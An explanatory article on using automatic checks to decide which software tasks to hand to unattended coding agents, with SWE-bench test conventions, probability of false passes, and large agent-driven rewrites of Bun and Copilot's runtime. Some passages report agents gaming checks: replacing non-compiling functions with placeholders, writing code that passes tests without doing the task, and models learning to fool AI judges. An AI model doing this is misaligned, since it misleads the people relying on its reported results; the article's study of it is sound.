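# Automatic checks as the test of which software tasks to give to unattended coding agents

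## What makes a software task automatically checkable?

Coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that can read and change source code, run commands and react to the output. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours. An agent is unattended if it works through the whole task without a person steering it. Developers have to decide which tasks to give to unattended agents, and a common rule of thumb is to hand over a task when a machine can check whether it is done. A check is any procedure that a machine can run on a code change and that returns pass or fail, such as a build or a test. By the same rule, people should keep the tasks that they judge by taste, user experience or how fast the software feels.

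### From bug report to merged change

Suppose an invoicing program refuses the date 31/12/2025. A user reports this as an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. A developer assigns the issue to Copilot cloud agent, the unattended agent of the code-hosting site GitHub. According to GitHub, the agent turns the issue into a checklist, opens a pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review) and adds edits to the pull request as it works. It can run the project's tests in its own temporary environment. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a hard limit of 59 minutes per session and one pull request per task.

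The next step is continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds, tests and other checks that a project runs on each proposed change. Developers call a change green when it passes every check. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person must by default press a button to start CI on Copilot's changes, because the CI scripts may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators have been able to turn this step off since March 2026 (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A reviewer then reads the change, and a maintainer, someone who decides what enters the project, merges it into the main code. If the project requires approvals, approval from the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count, so a second person has to review the change.

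The payments company Stripe has removed more of the human steps. Stripe's *Minions* describes the company's in-house agents, whose runs typically begin with a chat message and end with a pull request that has passed its automatic checks, with no interaction in between. Each time the agent submits code, automatic style and error checks run in less than five seconds. CI then selects from more than three million tests. If a test fails and has no automatic repair, the failure goes back to the agent, which may submit once more. The run ends after the second round of CI, whether or not the tests pass.

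Nobody watches Stripe's "fully unattended" coding agents work, but people review everything they produce, which is over 1,300 merged pull requests a week according to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*. Other companies have dropped human review for at least part of their code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that has reviewed and merged more than 331,000 changes. Some were written by human programmers, and others were written by an agent and merged without human review. At the web company Vercel, an agent reviews and merges most changes to the main repository (*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). The software company StrongDM has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

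AI reviewers can now approve code changes in ordinary software development. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a project requires. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

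How much a company relies on a check therefore depends on what it means by "unattended". If a person still reads each change, they may catch a mistake that the check missed, but if nobody does, the mistake reaches users.

### What a pass establishes

A check can pass a change that does not do what the person wanted (a false pass) or reject one that does (a false fail). The common kinds of check differ in how prone they are to each error.

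A successful build, in which a compiler or similar tool turns source code into a runnable program, shows that the code is well formed and that its pieces fit together, but not that its results are correct. For example, a date function that returns 1 January for every input will still build. A type checker goes a little further and confirms that each value is of the right kind, such as that the date function receives text and returns a date. But day and month are both whole numbers, so a type checker usually won't detect that a programmer has swapped them. A linter scans the source for breaches of style and for patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as an unused variable, and a clean result means only that it found none of these.

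Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A unit test checks one small piece of the program. An integration test checks several parts together, for example by reading an invoice from a file, storing it and printing the due date. A passing test shows that the program behaves correctly on the inputs tried, provided the expected results are correct. A reproduction test fails because of a reported bug and should pass once the bug is fixed. It is more informative than an ordinary test because the initial failure confirms that it detects the bug, but it also covers only its own inputs.

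If an older version of the program exists, a machine can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so nobody has to write down the expected answers. This suits a rewrite, where behaviour should stay the same. A pass means the new program agrees with the old one on those inputs, even where the old one was wrong. A strict comparison would be a poor check for the invoicing bug because the correct repair has to behave differently from the old program, which would produce a false fail.

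A formal proof is the strongest of these checks. The programmer or an agent writes a mathematical specification of what the code must do, and a machine verifies a proof that the code meets it. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains that a proof holds for every input, while a test suite tries only a finite number. The proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with such proofs, say that it is free of whole classes of programming error, but that users may expect things the proven properties do not capture. For example, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, where an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes.

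Verified software can still contain errors in places its proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with generated inputs. A passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) reports 105 million executions with no memory errors in the application code. The testing did find two bugs outside the proofs. One came from a missing specification, and the other from the runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assume to be correct.

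False fails are common in ordinary CI. Some tests are flaky, passing or failing at random on the same code, and Stripe's systems automatically open tickets to repair them. *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes a tool for PyTorch that uses a language model to sort CI failures into spurious and real ones. CI also cannot check everything that matters in a change. PyTorch's instructions for AI reviewers, *pr-review*, list code quality, whether the tests cover enough, security vulnerabilities, and whether the change breaks programs that relied on the old behaviour as things it cannot check.

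### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

*SWE-bench* (2023), by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, established a standard way to decide whether a coding agent has fixed a bug. It is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) drawn from 12 popular Python projects. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then kept only those where the original fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. A recent survey, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), still describes success in terms of tests that go from fail to pass.

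OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a hand-screened selection of 500 of the tasks, describes the convention that a solution must pass two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, which shows that the fix works. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and are meant to show that nothing else broke. The agent receives the issue and the code but never sees these held-out tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched, so damage elsewhere can go unnoticed.

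The invoicing bug shows how a wrong fix can satisfy both sets. The company writes dates with the day first, and the faulty function reads the month first:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y").date()
```

There is no month 31, so the function stops with an error on 31/12/2025. A reproduction test follows directly from the bug report:

```python
def test_last_day_of_year():
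    assert parse_date("31/12/2025") == date(2025, 12, 31)
```

The correct fix changes the format to `%d/%m/%Y`, day first. A wrong fix keeps the month-first reading and tries day-first only when an error occurs. Both fixes pass the reproduction test. They also pass an older test that 05/05/2025 means 5 May, as the original code did. With the wrong fix, both sets of tests pass, but an invoice dated 03/04/2025 still enters the books as 4 March instead of 3 April. The same happens on 132 days of the year, which are all the dates with a day of 12 or lower except the twelve where day and month are equal. The original function misread those dates too, but its crashes gave people a reason to look at it.

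A second assertion, that 03/04/2025 means 3 April, would reject the wrong fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) calls a test lax if it detects the bug but also accepts wrong fixes, as the date test does without the second assertion, and rigorous if it detects the bug and rejects wrong fixes. A misaligned test rejects the correct fix. Adding an assertion that 03/04/2025 means 4 March would make the date test misaligned. In the paper's example, the mathematics library SymPy left out necessary brackets when printing certain fractions, and the lax test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text.

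The researchers also gave an agent machine-written reproduction tests as guidance and measured the effect on the share of bugs it fixed. Rigorous tests raised the share by 8.5 percentage points, lax tests made no difference, and misaligned tests lowered it by 3.6 points. Rigorous and lax tests both go from fail to pass on the correct fix, so that change alone is not enough to tell whether a test is good.

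### Clarity and difficulty are separate matters

Tasks with good tests are often clearly described and easy, but checkability is a separate property. In OpenAI's screening of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, software developers separately rated how well the issue described the problem, whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and how long the work would take an experienced engineer. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for potentially unfair tests.

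One of OpenAI's examples shows how much a test can require that the task description leaves out. A user of the library scikit-learn had noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The test required a warning that the setting would be removed in a later version, in the exact wording that project members had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. Printing a warning is easy and the check is fully automatic, but nobody could have worked out the required warning from the user's question, so a sensible repair would have wrongly failed the test.

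"Add a sentence to the manual explaining this setting" is a clear and easy task, but no ordinary test can tell whether the sentence is any good. Making a large program pass its existing tests on a new type of processor might take weeks, but a machine could easily check whether the work had succeeded.

Whether a result is a "false fail" is sometimes debatable. Brand and Denain found a task where the issue was about negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes. They counted the task as faulty on a deliberately strict reading. A maintainer might well reply that a competent developer would have handled the minutes without being asked.

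Checkability, clarity and shortness are hard to separate in benchmark results. Brand and Denain count around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as ones an experienced engineer could finish within an hour, and the screening had removed unclear issues. An agent with a high score has therefore done well on tasks with all three properties, and we can't tell from the score how much each one contributed.

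### Three requests without a ready check

The requests "make this page feel less cluttered", "this seems slow" and "tidy this module" all come without a test that fails today and would pass once the work is done, each for a different reason.

The aim with the cluttered page is to make it feel less crowded to visitors. A script can count buttons or measure empty space, but a page with fewer buttons may still feel crowded, and an agent could improve the count by removing a button that people need.

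The complaint about speed can't be checked automatically, mostly because it lacks a number. A person has to specify which operation is slow, on what machine and with how much data, and how many milliseconds would be acceptable. A timing run can then return pass or fail.

Tidying code is only partly checkable. The module must behave as it did before, and a machine can look for changes by running existing tests or comparing it with the old version. Whether the module has become easier to read is a matter of opinion, so some teams use a measurable target instead. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's coding agent RACER works on removing dead code and reducing cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code. A machine can verify that the count is lower, though this doesn't necessarily mean the module is tidier.

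### Where GitHub draws the line

In its current guidance on choosing tasks for the cloud agent, GitHub suggests that newcomers start with bug fixes, changes to user-interface features, test coverage, documentation, accessibility and technical debt (shortcuts in old code that make later work harder). It lists four groups of work that developers may prefer to keep:

- complex and broadly scoped tasks, such as restructuring that spans several repositories or depends on deep knowledge of the business
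- sensitive and critical tasks, including security, personal data, authentication and incident response
- ambiguous tasks with open-ended or uncertain requirements
- tasks from which the developer wants to learn

GitHub divides the tasks by scope, risk and clarity. It treats checkability only as a help, asking for complete acceptance criteria and noting that Copilot is "more likely to produce good pull requests" if it can build and test its changes. The two lists don't separate tasks that can be checked automatically from those that can't. GitHub suggests interface changes and documentation as first tasks, though a test can rarely establish whether a page looks right or reads well. A login bug would fall under authentication, so GitHub would advise the developer to consider keeping it, even if it had an excellent reproduction test.

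Companies that accept some changes without human review sort them in a similar way. Vercel's classifier sends changes to authentication, payments and security to a person and lets styling and documentation through, because mistakes in those do less damage. Meta's RADAR system uses a model to estimate how likely each change is to cause a production incident. Changes made under an agent's standing instructions for a type of task can't skip review if earlier changes made under those instructions caused trouble. RADAR also runs automatic checks, so a change must both pass them and appear low-risk to skip human review.

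## Why should a pass-or-fail signal matter more when nobody is watching?

A developer who sits with a coding agent can see when it has misread the request, answer its questions and decide when the work is finished. An unattended agent lacks that help, but an automatic check can make up for some of it. The agent can run the check as it works, and afterwards the developer can rely on the result instead of inspecting every line. Coding agents have also had more practice at tasks that a machine can mark, because AI companies train them mostly on such tasks. People who defend the rule often merge the argument about supervision with the one about training, but the two have different weaknesses.

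### Practice before the task begins

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of whether AI will automate a job is therefore whether a machine can verify it. For a model to "practice" a task, he writes, the task must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt).

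Bug fixing meets these conditions well. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes how the team turns merged pull requests into exercises for Alibaba's language models. The method is close to the one used to build SWE-bench, so the models practise on the same kind of task that researchers later use to test them.

Jason Wei, another AI researcher, has turned the idea into a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that help:

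- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a machine can check a solution within seconds
- it can check many solutions at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse

A single pass-or-fail test does not give a graded score, although Wei points out that averaging over many examples produces one. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

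Keles, a blogger on software verification, offers prime factorisation as a counterexample. A computer can check a proposed set of prime factors just by multiplying them, but a failed check doesn't show how wrong the answer is, so a model has little to learn from. Keles concludes that a useful check has to show progress as well as success.

Wei's law, even if it is right, is about training, while a developer with a bug to fix wants to know whether to delegate that bug. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, separates two situations that people call verifiable. In one, the problem comes with a check, such as a coding task with its own tests. In the other, the model has trained on similar problems that had an answer key, but the new problem has none. A model that has practised on thousands of tested bugs may well repair the invoicing program from the previous section even if the project has no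 tests. A company might also have an excellent test for an in-house file format that no model has ever practised on. The training argument is a reason to expect agents to be good at certain kinds of work, but to justify leaving an agent alone with a particular task, we need to look at what the check does for that task.

### Running the check and trying again

Suppose the agent submits the wrong fix to the invoicing bug, the one that still reads the month first and tries the day first only after an error. A test that includes 03/04/2025 would fail and print the expected date, 3 April, and the actual result, 4 March. The agent can use that message to work out what is wrong and try again. If there is no such test and nobody is watching, nothing prompts a second attempt.

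The check also helps the agent decide when to stop, though agents make uneven use of it. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored the unfinished work at each step with the hidden tests. After Qwen3.6-27B first ran the project's own tests on its change and saw them pass, it issued 18 more commands on average. The work after that point accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) and 66% in another. In at least 80% of those runs in the first scaffold, the model then submitted the code it already had when the tests passed.

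The extra work sometimes helped. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run once the same code has passed twice. In the first scaffold, the rule saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by one percentage point, though the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than two points. In the second, where the agent far more often changed its code after a pass, the share fell by 2.8 points. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more solutions than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results. A pass on visible tests is therefore a reasonable signal to stop, but a developer has to find out how the particular agent behaves after a pass before relying on it.

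### Replacing some of the inspection

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define verifiability as how difficult and expensive it is to validate the outcome of a task. If validation is easy and dependable, as with a formal proof, the person delegating doesn't need to trust whoever did the work. For tasks that are hard to validate, such as open-ended research, they need either a worker they already trust or a lot of costly supervision.

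This framework's eleven task characteristics include verifiability, criticality (how bad a failure would be), and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects). An agent that deletes a customer database may pass a test confirming that the records are gone, but if it deleted the wrong database, the test can't restore them.

Developers seem to reason similarly. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used its model Claude. Respondents tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, and one praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They mostly kept design decisions and matters of taste for themselves, but said this boundary was moving as models improved. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

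These engineers had far weaker models than those of late 2026, so the 20% is out of date. Their reasoning also supports the rule less than it may appear to. One of them talked about being able to "sniff-check" the result, meaning that a person can tell at a glance whether it is right. A chart or a short script may be easy to verify this way without an automatic test, which is a good reason to delegate it, but a person still has to look at the result.

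A machine check saves more labour because a person writes it once and an agent can run it on every attempt. Wei similarly notes that checking a solution to a coding problem by reading it is tedious, but anyone can check it quickly with test cases that cover the problem well. The work of verification then comes at the start, when someone decides what to test.

### How much a green result is worth

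How far a check can replace a person depends on how often it is wrong and how often the agent is. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right. The check passes right work with probability *s* and wrong work with probability *a*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a green result is right is

P(right | green) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, and the agent is right half the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 475 of the 500 correct ones pass, and so do 50 of the 500 wrong ones. About 90% of the 525 attempts that pass are therefore correct.

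On a harder task, the agent might be right only 10% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, 95 of the 100 right ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 wrong ones. The check is no worse than before, but only 51% of the attempts that pass are right.

An unattended agent can keep trying until it gets a pass. On the hard task, each attempt has an 18.5% chance of passing, so 20 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one pass. But a pass on the twentieth attempt is no more trustworthy than one on the first, because every attempt has the same chance of being correct.

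| Attempts that are right | Wrong work that passes | Green on the first try | Green within 20 tries | Green results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 52.5% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.5% | 98% | 51% |
| 10% | 1% | 10.4% | 89% | 91% |

Retries make the hard task riskier if nobody reviews the outcome. With one attempt, there is a 9% chance that wrong work passes the check, and in most other cases the developer sees a failure and knows that the bug is still there. With up to 20 attempts, the chance that the agent finishes with wrong work that passed rises to 48%. A stronger check that cuts *a* from 10% to 1% lowers that chance to 8%.

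A person can make green results more trustworthy by steering the agent before the check or reviewing its changes afterward. A developer whose steering raises the share of right attempts from 10% to 50% raises the share of trustworthy green results from 51% to 90%, with the same check. Without that steering, a reviewer who catches four out of five wrong changes that passed, and rejects no right ones, raises it from 51% to 84%. An unattended agent has no steering, and if the team also skips review, it has only *s* and *a* to rely on.

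A false fail does less harm when the agent can easily try again than when it has only one attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which a language model judged whether each change was correct. With one attempt per task, accepting only changes that the model rated above 50% lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct changes.

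A pass counts as evidence only if *s* is larger than *a*, which may not be the case when an agent writes its own tests. *CVeDRL* (2026) applies the same theorem to machine-written tests, some of which contain wrong expected results. Under its simplified assumptions, when a test has a 50% chance of running the faulty part of a wrong program, a pass raises confidence only if more than two thirds of the tests have correct expected results.

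### When the attempts are alike

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that *p*, *s* and *a* stay the same between attempts. Neither assumption holds in practice. An agent that reads an error message may do better next time, which raises *p*. It may also write code that passes the test without doing the task, which raises *a*. And an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again.

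Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a standard mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tried.

Differences in difficulty also make a late pass less trustworthy than an early one. Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy for its agent (*p* = 0.5), half are hard (*p* = 0.1), and nobody knows which are which. With the original check, a green result on the first attempt is right 80% of the time. This falls to 61% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt and 52% if it comes on the tenth, because a task that has failed nine times is almost certainly hard. Stripe limits its agents to two rounds of CI, which avoids those late passes whether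 or not that is the limit's purpose.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect on short programming exercises. They simulated an agent that kept trying until a solution passed the exercise's ordinary tests, then judged that solution with a much larger set. A right solution earned one point and a wrong one lost between zero and eight. When wrong solutions lost points, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even if computing was free. For some weak models with a large penalty for errors, it was zero. The models are old, but the reason for the limit still holds, since more attempts don't improve the tests. Stroebl and colleagues contrast tests with proof checkers, which accept no invalid proofs. With a proof checker, an agent can safely make any number of attempts, provided the specification is right.

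A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but tests may catch a smaller share of them. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same kind of exercise and found that the share of wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that a strong model's passing solutions were more often right. Both findings can be true. If a model is right 90% of the time, its wrong work passes 31% of the time, and *s* is 95%, then more than 96% of its passing solutions are right. For a model that is right 10% of the time and whose wrong work passes only 1.5% of the time, the figure is 88%. A team that changes models can't assume that its tests will still let through the same share of mistakes.

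Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In another of Iyengar's datasets, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong mathematics answers. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference there, but it raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions.

### Is checking really easier than doing?

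The rule works best when a result is easier to check than to produce. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve and a moment to check. Wei notes that checking can also take as long as producing the result, or longer. Reading through someone else's data-processing program to confirm it works may take as long as writing one, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

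People often support the claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one with an idea from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. But NP includes only problems chosen for being easy to check, and outside it checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. This limit matters less in practice because a maintainer doesn't have to judge every possible program, and can send back a change that is too tangled to assess and ask for a simpler one.

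This argument has gone on for a long time on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) traces much of Wentworth's disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to it. In Wentworth's telling, Christiano thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Wentworth thinks that most products he owns have faults he failed to notice when buying them. For example, a desk and screen may seem fine until his neck hurts hours later. He argues that buyers can easily get the properties that are easy to verify, but that those rarely include everything that matters.

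One commenter replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim, since checking can be hard and still be easier than doing. The commenter argued that hidden faults in a refrigerator are a reason not to buy one only if building a better one would be easier than noticing the faults.

Both sides have a point about coding agents, because they are answering different questions. As the commenter says, whether delegation saves effort depends on the comparison with doing the work. If a developer would have made the same mistake, delegating the task hasn't lowered quality. Whether a team can merge the result unread depends on how many wrong changes get past the check, and that number isn't reduced by the fact that writing the code would have been harder still. The lax date test fits Wentworth's description well, because its author thought of 31 December, which had caused the crash, but not of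 3 April.

The Qwen team goes further and argues that checking a coding agent's solution, which used to be easier than producing one, is now the harder part because models can produce complicated solutions with little trouble. Tests can only approximate what a person wants, and people often don't know their full requirements until they see a result that violates one.

The paper doesn't compare the time it takes to write code with the time it takes to check it, so the reversal is more an argument than a measurement. Some of its results do show that good checks are hard to get. The team built an AI judge to screen its training exercises and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Even when it could see the original fix, the judge was worse at deciding whether the tests matched the instructions (81 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) than whether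 the instructions were clear (91). Exercises that a model never solved were also much more likely to have poor instructions or tests, so a long run of failures may mean that the check is at fault.

The team judges a check by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability is whether it is practical to run in the quantities needed. Faithfulness is how much of the person's real intention it covers. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay reliable across varied work, including work by a model that has learned to exploit its weaknesses. In the team's view, most existing methods have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges are scalable and more faithful, but a model can learn to fool them as it improves, as the team found when it trained models to build web pages. Expert human review is faithful and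 robust, but there are not enough experts.

The Qwen team wrote this about training, where a model makes a vast number of attempts against the same check and can find its gaps. When a developer delegates a single bug fix, the model has far fewer chances to exploit a gap in the test. But reviewers are in short supply in daily work too. At a company like Stripe, where people review everything the agents produce, each increase in output means more reviewers, less careful reading or more reliance on the tests.

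## How large a task can a strong check carry?

Most of the examples so far have been bug fixes that an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. In 2026 several programmers reported that agents had finished far larger jobs in days or months, including rewrites of hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Each project had a demanding check in place before the agents started. These projects are the best evidence for the rule, although people did more of the work than the headline figures suggest.

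### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

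The check was Bun's own test suite. The tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun, so the same tests work whichever language Bun itself is written in. The suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions on one Linux system, by Bun's count.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the full translation in four copies of the repository. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the code change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught mistakes that the compiler had accepted, such as memory that the program would have released twice.

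The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days, and none of the code worked at that point. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the basic commands running and turned to the tests. In the first CI run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and after another day and a half everything passed on Linux. Sumner merged the port when the whole suite passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same job by hand.

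The agents were not strictly unattended. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the repository ran commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced functions that didn't compile with placeholders. A person reading the output noticed the placeholders, which a successful build can't reveal.

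Sumner also made the decisions that could not be left to tests. One was to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed a lot of temporary code. Another was to keep Bun's old design, even where a Rust programmer would have chosen something different. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried several commands and read much of the new code alongside the old.

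Even a suite this thorough produced a false fail. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun stopped with an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

There were also false passes. By 8 July 2026, Bun had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The article explains four of the 19:

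- The old code carried out a necessary step inside an assertion, a built-in sanity check. Rust leaves that kind of assertion out of release builds, so the step disappeared too, and live reloading broke for some web projects.
- Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes. The old version had ignored the last byte.
- The port contained a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects went over the limit.
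- One command printed a stray "r" after the names of packages.

A small bug fix can be judged right or wrong, but a port of this size almost certainly contains mistakes even when every test passes, so the useful questions are how many remain and how serious they are. Nineteen known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust is a low number, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. But the regression count covers less than two months of use.

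The Rust version of Bun was already in wide use. It was still a preview in July, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had run on it since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account. Since the merge, Bun's developers have strengthened the check by running generated inputs through Bun's parsers around the clock. These 100 billion runs have led to around 15 pull requests, which people review.

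### Replacing Copilot's runtime piece by piece

GitHub rewrote the runtime of its Copilot agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The runtime manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the work took about three and a half months, around $120,000 in model use and roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The engineer, Stephen Toub (2026), writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two.

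Unlike Bun, GitHub moved one component with each pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests and says that GitHub used automated testing, human review, and a bridge that let the Rust and TypeScript parts work together. Each old component defined what its replacement had to do. Working in stages also means that if something breaks after a release, developers can start by checking the parts that just changed, instead of having to search the whole program as they did with Bun.

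The human review can't have been very close. If all the new code arrived through those 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. He also notes that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, contrary to the popular story of one engineer with a team of agents.

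Engineer's Codex considers rewrites especially suitable for agents because the existing application acts as a specification, but warns that agents miss its hidden behaviour. For example, the old version of Bun dropped an odd byte because of how a helper function rounded a division, and evidently no test covered the case. A developer writing a specification from scratch would probably not have mentioned it either.

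Checking new code against an old program is also only as reliable as the comparison used. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to translate OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They guided the work with public benchmarks, which measure how many tasks a coding agent solves. A translation could match the original's score and still lack features that none of the tasks use. Bun's suite, which tests individual functions and commands, is a much stricter comparison.

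### A new compiler with an old one as its judge

An existing program can serve as the check for a new one even if the agents don't translate its code. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes such a project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). C is decades old, so large public test suites for its compilers already exist.

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the compiler for about two weeks and wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. The result could compile Linux for three processor families. It passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including a notoriously difficult one from GCC, a widely used free compiler. Carlini steered the agents much less than Sumner did and put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. He thinks the check has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will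 solve the wrong problem.

The test suites helped divide the work, since each agent could take a different failing test. Compiling Linux was harder to share because it is a single huge job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. To solve this, Carlini compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in that selection, and further rounds could narrow it down.

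The compiler still relied on GCC for a piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and tests that compare a program's output with the expected output wouldn't reveal that slowness. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini only partly succeeded in removing the compiler's remaining limits. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a newer one might get further with the same tests.

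### Proofs about 123 libraries

A formal proof covers every possible input, unlike the test suites for Bun and for C compilers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Carlini was one of the researchers.

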